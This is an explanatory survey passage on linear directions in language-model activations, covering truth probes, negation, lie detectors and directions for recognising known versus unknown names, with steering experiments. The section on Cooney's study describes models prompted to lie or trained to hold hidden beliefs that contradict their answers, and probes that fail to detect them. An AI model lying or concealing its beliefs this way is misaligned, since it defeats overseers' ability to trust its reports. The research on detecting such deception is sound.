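Training fits all these vectors jointly so that the score predicts the concept. A second term in the training objective rewards each correction for predicting the concept on its own, and an optional third term penalises the shared direction, w₀, for working better in some settings than in others. On new data, one can use w₀ alone, or add the correction if the setting is known.

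The researchers trained on data in which the setting matched the label 95% of the time, then weakened or reversed the link. The table shows how accurately each method recognised harmful prompts in Gemma-2B.

| Link between setting and label in the test | Difference in means | Logistic regression | CARE, shared direction | CARE with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94.7% | 94.5% | 91.0% | 96.7% |
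| None | 69.3% | 70.8% | 86.8% | 70.4% |
| Reversed | 44.0% | 46.5% | 81.5% | 43.4% |

The shared direction lost a few points on familiar data but gained 35 or more on reversed data. With the correction, CARE did no better than the simple methods on the reversed data. A plausible reason is that the corrections capture the link between setting and label, so the shared direction can follow the concept.

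One of the two versions of CARE had the best accuracy in 28 of 30 comparisons, which covered several models and three concepts: harmful prompts, toxicity and whether a subject is singular or plural. But at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, the shared direction still classified only 44.5% of prompts correctly after the reversal, which is worse than guessing.

The method also helped on data from other sources. On 400 prompts from WildGuard, a separate safety dataset, the shared direction was 79.7% accurate, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. On toxic statements about five groups of people absent from the training data, the method did best in 11 of 15 tests.

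CARE's advantage was smaller when the directions were used to change the model's output. It had the strongest effect in 19 of the 30 comparisons. Difference in means had the strongest effect in the other 11, often with a direction that classified poorly. This fits the earlier evidence that different directions work best for reading and for steering. The main comparison also omits an obvious baseline. Anyone who knows the settings could weight the examples so that positives and negatives count equally within each setting, which would remove the misleading link before computing a difference in means.

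Further training can also change a direction. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained further by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The directions separating maths problems from factual questions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 between the two versions, though each worked almost perfectly in its own model. A direction therefore needs to be tested again after the model is trained further.

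### A checklist for a formality direction

Suppose a researcher computes the difference in mean activations between 300 formal and 300 informal emails at one layer, and wants to know whether this direction stands for formality.

1. Score emails that played no part in finding the direction. If the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.60, the direction mostly reflects peculiarities of the first 600.
2. Give each writer a random label, extract a direction for these labels and test it on other emails by the same people. If it succeeds, the method can recognise writers, and the first test needs new ones.
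3. Train a classifier on word counts and length. Then compare it with the direction on texts where the usual clues mislead, such as short formal notes and long, chatty messages. The direction should beat both the classifier and chance.
4. Remove the component along the direction while the model writes formal letters. They should become less formal, and random edits of the same length should have much less effect.
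5. Swap the component between a formal and an informal version of the same email, preferably in the residual stream. If the swap works inside a feedforward layer but replacing all of the layer's hidden values does not, suspect an inactive pathway.
6. Steer several hundred varied prompts and count how many answers become more formal and how many less. Compare the result with simply asking the model to write formally.
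7. Check the edited texts from steps 4 to 6 for changes in politeness, length, factual accuracy and fluency.
8. Repeat the tests with the same direction on text messages and court rulings, and again whenever the model receives further training.

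## Is there a direction for truth?

A truth direction would separate true statements from false ones on any subject and in any wording. It could reveal when a model repeats a common misconception even though its activations contain the correct answer. Truth is harder to isolate than sentiment because true statements tend to be more probable and people are more likely to believe them. A probe could learn either of these properties instead of truth.

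### A search without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that doesn't require knowing which statements are true. CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and takes the activation at the last token of each. The most obvious difference between these activations is the final word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then gives the two texts probabilities of being true, p₊ and p₋. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

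[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain answers. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

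Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. The researchers also placed wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggested that it had found something more stable than the model's output.

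Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose half the texts end with "banana" and half with "shed". A probe could give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 for every banana text, and do the opposite for every shed text. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, even though the probe only indicates which word was added.

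The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added one of the two words at random to each prompt about a film review and ran CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS predicted the reviews' sentiment no better than chance. Many of its runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting weights, identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

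Principal component analysis and k-means also found the added word. All three methods seem to find whatever varies most prominently. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, and that CCS relies on the implicit assumption that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

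### From numbers to Spanish words

With labels, a researcher can at least specify what the probe should predict. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) assembled simple statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Activation patching suggested that the 13-billion-parameter model stores information about a statement's truth at the last word and full stop, much as Pythia stores sentiment at commas.

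Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy in the two larger models. The two topics share little wording, so this transfer is good evidence of a general feature. (The previous section covered how to test for wording that gives the label away.)

The feature is also not just probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark trained another set of probes on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely final words. On some datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated, these probes did worse than chance at classifying statements as true or false.

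To test whether the model uses the directions, the researchers added them to the activations of false statements and subtracted them from those of true ones. The model then labeled each statement as true or false. A score of 0 means that the edit had no effect, and 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse. The table shows results for Spanish translations in the 13-billion-parameter model.

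| Training text | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The three truth probes classified the translations about equally well, but the difference in means changed the answers much more. A direction for probable text also changed many answers (last row), which complicates the interpretation. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability are strongly correlated for the translations (0.95 in the largest model). They also acknowledge that such uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

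### Why negation reverses the score

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that an earlier kind of truth probe failed on negated statements. They trained small neural networks on activations from LLaMA 30B, using only affirmative statements. The probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to just 53% to 60%.

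They concluded that the probes had learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative statements. Marks and Tegmark mention one candidate, which is how closely the terms in a statement are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated both in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "Beijing is not in China", which is false.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions:

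activation ≈ dataset average + τ × t_G + τ × p × t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth axis, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity axis, t_P, does this only for affirmative statements and points the opposite way for negated ones.

Suppose that t_G = (1, 0), t_P = (0, 2) and the averages are zero. Four statements then have these activations:

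| Statement | Activation | Dot product with (1, 2) | Dot product with t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The difference in means for the two affirmative statements points along (1, 2). This direction separates them, but the false negated statement scores higher on it than the true one. If we use all four statements, the polarity parts cancel and the difference in means points along t_G.

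The reversal depends on the lengths of the axes. When they are perpendicular, the affirmative direction gives a true negated statement a score of

(length of t_G)² − (length of t_P)²

which is 1 − 4 = −3 here. With equally long axes the score is zero, so the probe can't separate negated statements at all. With a shorter polarity axis, the probe works on both forms.

Bürger and colleagues estimated the axes at layer 12 of LLaMA 3 8B and tested them on topics they had left out. The general axis was accurate for both affirmative and negated statements, while the polarity axis was wrong about almost every negated one. The general axis also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or". A classifier based on the two axes was 94% accurate on simple statements. The conference slides for *Truth is Universal* report 93.8% accuracy at detecting a model's lies in 52 more realistic scenarios.

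### What changes in the middle layers

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly on other such statements. But on negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that false statements almost always scored higher than true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way also worked on negated statements.

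The two axes explain this change. At layer 7, the polarity axis accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general axis for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general axis became dominant and the polarity axis faded. In the formula above, this corresponds to the polarity axis getting shorter. The two-dimensional picture at layer 12 therefore seems to show a temporary stage of processing.

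Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

The later direction still doesn't cover every kind of truth. At layer 25, a probe trained on simple city facts also worked on negations and on combinations of two facts. It did much worse on statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on five-city lists had an AUROC of 0.82, so these activations did contain linear information about truth. But a probe trained on two-city lists reached only 0.57 on five-city lists, probably because the model can check two cities without counting.

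Probes showed a similar limit on arithmetic. Those trained on calculations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did worse on calculations with two operations and worse still on those with three. Poulis and colleagues note that the harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the decline.

Instructions also changed the truth directions. When "Is the following correct?" preceded a simple fact, the truth direction in some layers was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Such instructions also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. A probe trained on two-operation calculations transferred weakly to simple facts without an instruction, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one.

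### Does the number of dimensions depend on knowledge?

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, argues that models represent truth along a single direction for facts they know and across more dimensions for facts they don't. The study covers 14 small models and uses pairs of statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each pair, Vicidomini subtracts one statement's activation from the other's, then takes the main axis of these differences across pairs. The table compares the AUROC of this axis with that of a logistic regression probe in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

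| Statements | Main axis | Linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Qwen completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts correctly, so it probably didn't know many of these facts. Both methods did worse on them, but the gap between the methods grew by only 0.011, which is very little given that the first row is based on 45 pairs. The gap grew much more when the statements came from two different datasets, which suggests that it depends more on how varied the statements are than on whether Qwen knows the facts.

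The gap is also a questionable measure of how many dimensions truth has. A linear probe computes a single weighted sum, so it too uses only one direction. The gap shows that the main axis of the differences isn't the best direction for reading truth, which can happen even if truth has only one dimension.

Vicidomini reports that within each model family, the gap shrinks as knowledge increases, but the study's figures include exceptions. Between the two Granite models, knowledge rose from 26% to 34%, and the gap grew slightly, from 0.144 to 0.150. The Gemma model with slightly less knowledge had a much smaller gap (0.007) than the other (0.098).

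The study gives stronger support to the account of negation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the affirmative axis had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general truth axis reached 0.954 on negated ones. When the pairs included both forms, the main axis of the differences was almost the same as the polarity axis (cosine similarity 0.959) and much less similar to the general truth axis (0.157). The most prominent direction was therefore not the one for truth, which is the problem Farquhar and colleagues identified.

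### Why would predicting text require truth?

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects that the first claim is false can therefore predict the second one better.

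The evidence cited is a collection of news articles in which annotators marked 2.1% of events as certainly false. Two events in the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support because the labels indicate whether an event took place according to the article. If an article accurately reported that a meeting did not take place, the meeting would be labeled "false".

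The researchers therefore built an artificial language. Each text contains two pairs of a subject and an answer, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Both answers are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. A model that recognises whether the first answer is correct also knows whether to expect a correct second one. If there are very many possible answers, this saves

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

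bits when predicting the second answer. The saving is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

They trained a transformer with one attention layer and no feedforward network. Its attention combines information from the first subject and its answer. In simplified form, "France" adds the expected answer, "Paris", and subtracts "France", while the token "Paris" does the reverse:

- France Paris: (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0
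- France Rome: (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome) = a vector of length 2

The names stand for perpendicular vectors of length 1. A correct answer cancels the expected vector, so only wrong answers leave a remainder. These remainders point in many directions, so they don't yet form a single truth direction.

Normalisation then scales every activation to the same length. Suppose each activation is the sum of the remainder and a fixed vector of length 3 perpendicular to it. The remainder has length 0 for the true pair and 2 for the false one. After the whole activation is scaled to length 1, the fixed vector's length is 3/3 = 1 for the true pair and 3/√(9 + 4) = 0.83 for the false one, so projection onto the fixed vector now separates the two. The same scaling makes the model more confident in the correct second answer after a true pair.

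When the researchers trained all the model's weights, including the embeddings, with ρ = 0.99, learning had two phases. Within about 1,000 training batches, the model memorised the correct answers and predicted them even after a false pair. True and false texts abruptly became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model stopped predicting a correct answer after a false pair. Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two phases.

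In Llama 3 8B, the correct final word of a factual sentence was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference in means between true and false statements tended to raise the probability again. Both results fit the hypothesis, but Ravfogel and colleagues don't expect real language models to use exactly the same mechanism. Their artificial language also defines "true" as the most frequent answer for a subject, so a similar mechanism would classify a myth as true if the training text repeated it often enough.

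### Whose truth?

A text can present several people's beliefs, and a probe may find the wrong person's. In another experiment with film reviews, Farquhar and colleagues randomly added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each review, then asked the model for its own view. In Chinchilla, CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model showed as clear an effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically.

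In a subtler version, every prompt included the same description of Alice's general attitude but not her opinion of the particular text. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes learned Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

Language models seem to represent both what a character in a story believes and what is actually true. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues reported that linear probes could read both from a model's activations. Editing these representations changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs. If a truth probe was trained on isolated statements, we can't tell from that training whether its output will match the character's belief or the facts when the character is mistaken.

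The model can also play a character itself. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers, the probes scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

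The probe might simply have learned which answer the model was expected to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore included opposite-day examples in the training data, which forced the new probe to ignore that instruction. They measured its success by the sum, over all questions, of

score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer

A negative total means the direction has reversed. Throughout two long conversations, the total stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. One conversation was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model promoted the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The second provides clearer evidence because the correct answers are less disputed.

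In both conversations, the researchers replayed existing text as if Gemma had written it. They found a similar reversal when Gemma did write its own side of the conversation about consciousness. Gemma's answers changed along with its activations. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

When two copies of a model argued for and against being conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed them. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the activations follow the role the model is playing and do not show a lasting change of belief. The switching is good evidence for this, although the study covers few conversations. The study also measures activations after the model has answered, so it can't show that these directions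 caused the answer.

The reversals are a problem for lie detectors, which need to identify what a model takes to be true when its output contradicts it. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors, two of them activation probes. On 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, prompted to lie, all four worked better on the more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted their answers, both activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, which judged the models' written reasoning, kept a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Part of that success came from the choice of models, because Cooney had used the same kind of written reasoning to verify their hidden beliefs.

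## Is there a direction for recognising what a question is about?

A truth probe scores an existing statement. Before a model answers a question, it matters whether the model has learned anything about the person, film or city the question mentions. If it hasn't, it can decline to answer or hallucinate, which means inventing an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for directions that separate the names a model recognises from those it doesn't.

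### Labelling names as known or unknown

The researchers took between 7,487 and 10,895 names each of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Wikidata lists attributes for each name, such as a film's director and release date. The researchers had two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, complete sentences about these attributes, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded names with exactly one right answer.

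The labels therefore describe what a particular model can recall, not how famous a name is. Some are wrong, because a model can guess a city's country from the sound of its name, or recall a lot about a film but miss the attributes in the database.

### Choosing a direction

Ferrando and colleagues did not train a probe on these labels. They searched the dictionaries of existing sparse autoencoders, one for each layer of Gemma 2. They took the activation at the last token of each name, where the model has processed the whole name, and noted which dictionary directions fired, meaning that their strength was above zero. Each direction received a separation score:

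score for "known" = share of known names on which it fires − share of unknown names on which it fires

The score for "unknown" is the same difference with the opposite sign. A direction that fires on 95% of known players and 5% of unknown players has a "known" score of 0.90. However, it might respond only to basketball stars. The researchers therefore computed the score separately for each type of name and ranked the directions by their lowest score. Invented numbers show why:

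| Direction | Players | Films | Songs | Cities | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Direction A has the higher average but carries no information about cities. Direction B works for all four types, so it is more likely to reflect recognition in general. The researchers also excluded directions that fired on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text. They then chose one "known" and one "unknown" direction from across all the layers. The best candidates came from the middle layers.

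In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" direction is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the "unknown" direction is active on the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

### New songs and predictable words

Ferrando and colleagues checked the directions on 283 songs released after the training cutoff, whose names the models could not have learned. They also included Llama 3.1 8B, whose directions they had found in the same way.

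| Share of new songs on which it fires | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Known" direction | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| "Unknown" direction | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The differences have the expected sign in all three models, but in Gemma the "unknown" direction missed nearly half of the new songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data, since a new song can share its title with an old one.

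The directions might also track how predictable a token is. The last word of a famous title is easier to predict from the words before it than the last word of an obscure title. On ordinary web text, the correlation between a direction's strength and the probability of the token was at most 0.07. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because each direction was zero on more than 97% of the tokens and could hardly correlate strongly with anything that varies across all of them. A better test would compare known and unknown names that are equally predictable.

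### Making a model decline or invent an answer

The chat version of Gemma 2 sometimes declines to answer a question because it lacks the information. Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 questions about unknown names and steered it at the last token of the name and at the tokens between the question and the reply. They ran the same test with ten random dictionary directions as a baseline.

Gemma 2 2B declined almost every question, for all four types of name, with the "unknown" direction added. It declined slightly less often with the "known" direction added than without steering. It declined much less often after the researchers changed its weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction.

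In one example, Gemma normally declines to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when the "known" direction was added. In another, adding the "unknown" direction made it decline to answer a question about a famous player.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had only learned to predict text, but their directions changed how often the chat model declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that chat training reused a distinction already present in the base model.

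The effect depended on the steering strength. The unedited model had no knowledge of the player Leo Barnhorst, but when asked where he was born, it answered "Berlin, Germany". At strengths of 200 to 400, it declined to answer. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 900 it also changed his name to "Leo Barnhart". The main experiments used strengths of 400 to 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the activation. The results were weaker in the other models. In Llama, adding the "known" direction did not make the model decline less often.

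### Attention to the name

The directions also affect how the model retrieves facts. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads copy attributes from there to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these later heads promotes words such as "NBA", "basketball" and "Clippers".

In Gemma 2 2B, the later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction at a known name reduced attention to that name, and adding the "known" direction at an unknown name increased it. The researchers compared these effects with those of ten random dictionary directions. The "known" direction raised attention significantly more than all ten in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The "unknown" direction lowered attention more than nine of the ten in Gemma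 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best "unknown" direction in Gemma 2 9B lowered it more than nine of the ten.

A name that activates the "unknown" direction may therefore make the model both more likely to decline and less able to retrieve facts.

### Declining by default

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic described a fuller mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a dictionary of features, similar to that of a sparse autoencoder, and traced which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to a particular answer. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and declined. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The difference seems to arise in four steps:

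1. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant activate "can't answer" features.
2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features further.
3. If the model has learned about the person, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These suppress the "can't answer" and "unfamiliar name" features, and the model answers.

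The model therefore declines to answer by default, unless it recognises what the question is about. This default seems to come from training the model as an assistant. Without the chat format, Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a plausible guess.

A simplified formula shows how this mechanism can fail. Suppose that

strength of "can't answer" = the larger of 0 and (1 − 2 × recognition)

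A recognition of 0, as for Batkin, gives 1, and the model declines. A recognition of 1, as for Jordan, gives 0, and it answers. But a recognition of 0.5 also gives 0. A name that is only fairly familiar can then switch off the default even if the model doesn't know the particular fact. (The next section examines whether activations show that an answer will be correct.)

The researchers found a real case of this kind. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and Haiku declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. Haiku declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, but activating the "known answer" features made it hallucinate.

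Activating the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. But activating the "unfamiliar name" features for Michael Jordan was not enough to make it decline to answer. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Do the directions matter at normal strengths?

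An edit twice as long as the activation could change the answer through pathways the model does not normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this with the two directions that Ferrando and colleagues chose in Gemma 2 2B. They first confirmed the original findings. On 800 names, the "known" direction had an AUROC of 0.87 and the "unknown" direction 0.75. Steering with the "unknown" direction made the chat model decline 79% of questions, up from 33%.

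They then set the strength of the "unknown" direction at the name's last token to a value near the top of its normal range. The share of questions the model declined rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. The original steering pushes the strength above any value they saw in unedited activations. Setting it to that higher value raised the share by 12 points.

Another test used 148 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair about a known name and the other about an unknown name. Gemma declined to answer 27.7 percentage points more often when the name was unknown. Che and Li swapped the strength of a direction between the two questions in a pair and measured how much of this gap the swap reproduced or removed. Because a small effect might mean that the dictionary had split recognition across several directions, they repeated the test using the difference in means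 between known and unknown names as the direction. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on a separate set of 400 pairs.

| Direction | Gap reproduced at known names | Gap removed at unknown names |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" direction, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| "Known" direction, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Difference in means, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Difference in means, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the four results for the dictionary directions differed clearly from zero. The difference in means had larger effects, but the two models differed in which swap worked better. In Llama, giving a known name the value of an unknown one made the model decline almost as often as it does for unknown names. The reverse swap changed little, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, swapping values was better at removing the tendency to decline than at producing it.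 All these edits changed a single token at a single layer, so they could understate what a direction does across the whole model.

Che and Li also compared questions that use a common name, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free", with questions that use a rare alias, "BFP4F". Gemma was 11.2 percentage points more accurate with the common names. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the alias raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only its strength along the "known" direction lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The activation at the name therefore contained the information needed to answer, but hardly any of that information lay along the "known" direction.

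Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report a similar gap between reading and steering in the same chat model. They asked it about invented places and people, for example "What is the capital of Norlandia?". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe perfectly separated these questions from questions about real things. They then added the difference in means to make the model decline more often, but it declined less often. Amplifying a dictionary direction that fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones also failed to make the model decline more often, even at 50 times the direction's normal strength.

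The perfect score may be partly because the invented names look invented. Galeone and colleagues respond that the output of one attention head also separated obscure real names from common ones almost perfectly. They emphasise an angle of 83 degrees between the direction that detects invented names and the one that makes the model decline. This angle is less informative, because they built both directions from short lists of words that might begin a reply, such as "Unfortunately" and "cannot", and because they found that such angles do not predict whether steering will work.

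### Familiarity as a matter of degree

The studies so far treat names as either known or unknown. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (July 2026), Brzezinka asked whether activations also show how familiar a name is. The study covers 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and 240 invented ones. The real ones range from obscure to famous and are split into ten equal groups by Polish Wikipedia page views.

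Brzezinka asked twelve models questions such as "Who is …? Answer in one sentence" in Polish and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. Brzezinka then trained a linear probe to separate the most popular 30% of real names from invented ones, and computed the rank correlation between the probe's score and page views among the real names.

| Model family | Focus on Polish | Correlation with popularity |
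|---|---|---|
| Bielik (4 models) | Built for Polish | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM (3 models) | Further training on Polish text | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 (2 models) | None in particular | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 (3 models) | None in particular | about 0 to 0.11 |

Size alone does not explain the difference, since the correlation stayed low in Qwen3 from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In two of the PLLuM models, the correlation rose after the Polish training, from 0.10 to 0.28 in the one based on Mistral NeMo and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the one based on Llama 3.1 8B.

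Gemma 4 and Qwen3 could still distinguish real names from invented ones. The largest Gemma 4 model had an AUROC of 0.87 and the largest Qwen3 model 0.86, compared with 0.93 for Bielik and 0.90 for PLLuM. A classifier that used only the letters in the names reached 0.79, so spelling explains only part of these scores. The weak gradation in Gemma 4 and Qwen3 may reflect how little they have learned about minor Polish figures, and they might well show a clear gradation for American ones.

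Brzezinka also tested whether the probes depended on the language of the question, using four Bielik models, two Gemma 4 models and an earlier set of names. Probes trained on Polish questions and tested on English ones, or the reverse, kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC, but the same names appeared in the training and test questions. With new names, the Bielik probes kept 98% to 100%, but the Gemma 4 probes kept only 74% to 93%.

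### Turning refusals on and off in Gemma 4

Of the largest models in the four families, only Gemma 4 12B ever declined to answer. The other three each gave 1,600 answers, including 400 about invented names. A model can therefore contain a readable familiarity signal without using it to decline questions. Gemma declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people but only 3% of the time for cities, so familiarity was not the only influence on its behaviour.

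To steer this behaviour, Brzezinka computed the difference in means between 42 well-known athletes and 84 unfamiliar ones, half obscure and half invented. The table shows how often Gemma declined to answer as Brzezinka added or subtracted this direction at layer 30.

| Athletes | Unedited | Towards familiar | Towards unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure but real | 81% | 0% | – |
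| Invented | 64% | 0% | – |

When steered towards "familiar", the model wrote fluent, invented biographies of unfamiliar people. Random directions of the same length never made it decline, and at these strengths they ruined the text. The familiarity direction had a cosine similarity of only −0.14 with a separate direction for declining, so the two directions were not the same.

These edits were smaller than those in the Gemma 2 experiments. The added vector was about 13% as long as the activation when steering towards "familiar" and 39% when steering towards "unfamiliar". However, Brzezinka added it at every token, including those of the answer, and tested the direction on the same athletes used to find it. The experiment shows that one direction can control whether Gemma 4 declines to answer but, as Brzezinka points out, not that the model's decision normally depends on that direction.

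### Specific answers about unfamiliar names

Someone who doesn't know where the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper was born can honestly say "somewhere in Australia" instead of declining to answer. Paul Grice argued in 1975 that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs, but only assert what they know. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested whether language models give a more general answer when they don't know the specific one.

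The August 2026 study used the Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, because their training text is public. The researchers took sentences about real people, companies and products and replaced the names with similar invented ones. They used samples to confirm that the invented names were almost absent from the training text. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name at most twice.

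Linear probes at the last token of the name separated real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. Other probes, applied just before the completion, predicted whether it would be specific ("Victoria") or general ("a region in Australia"). The activations therefore contained both pieces of information needed to fall back on a general completion when the name was invented. But the models mostly gave specific completions, whether the name was real or invented.

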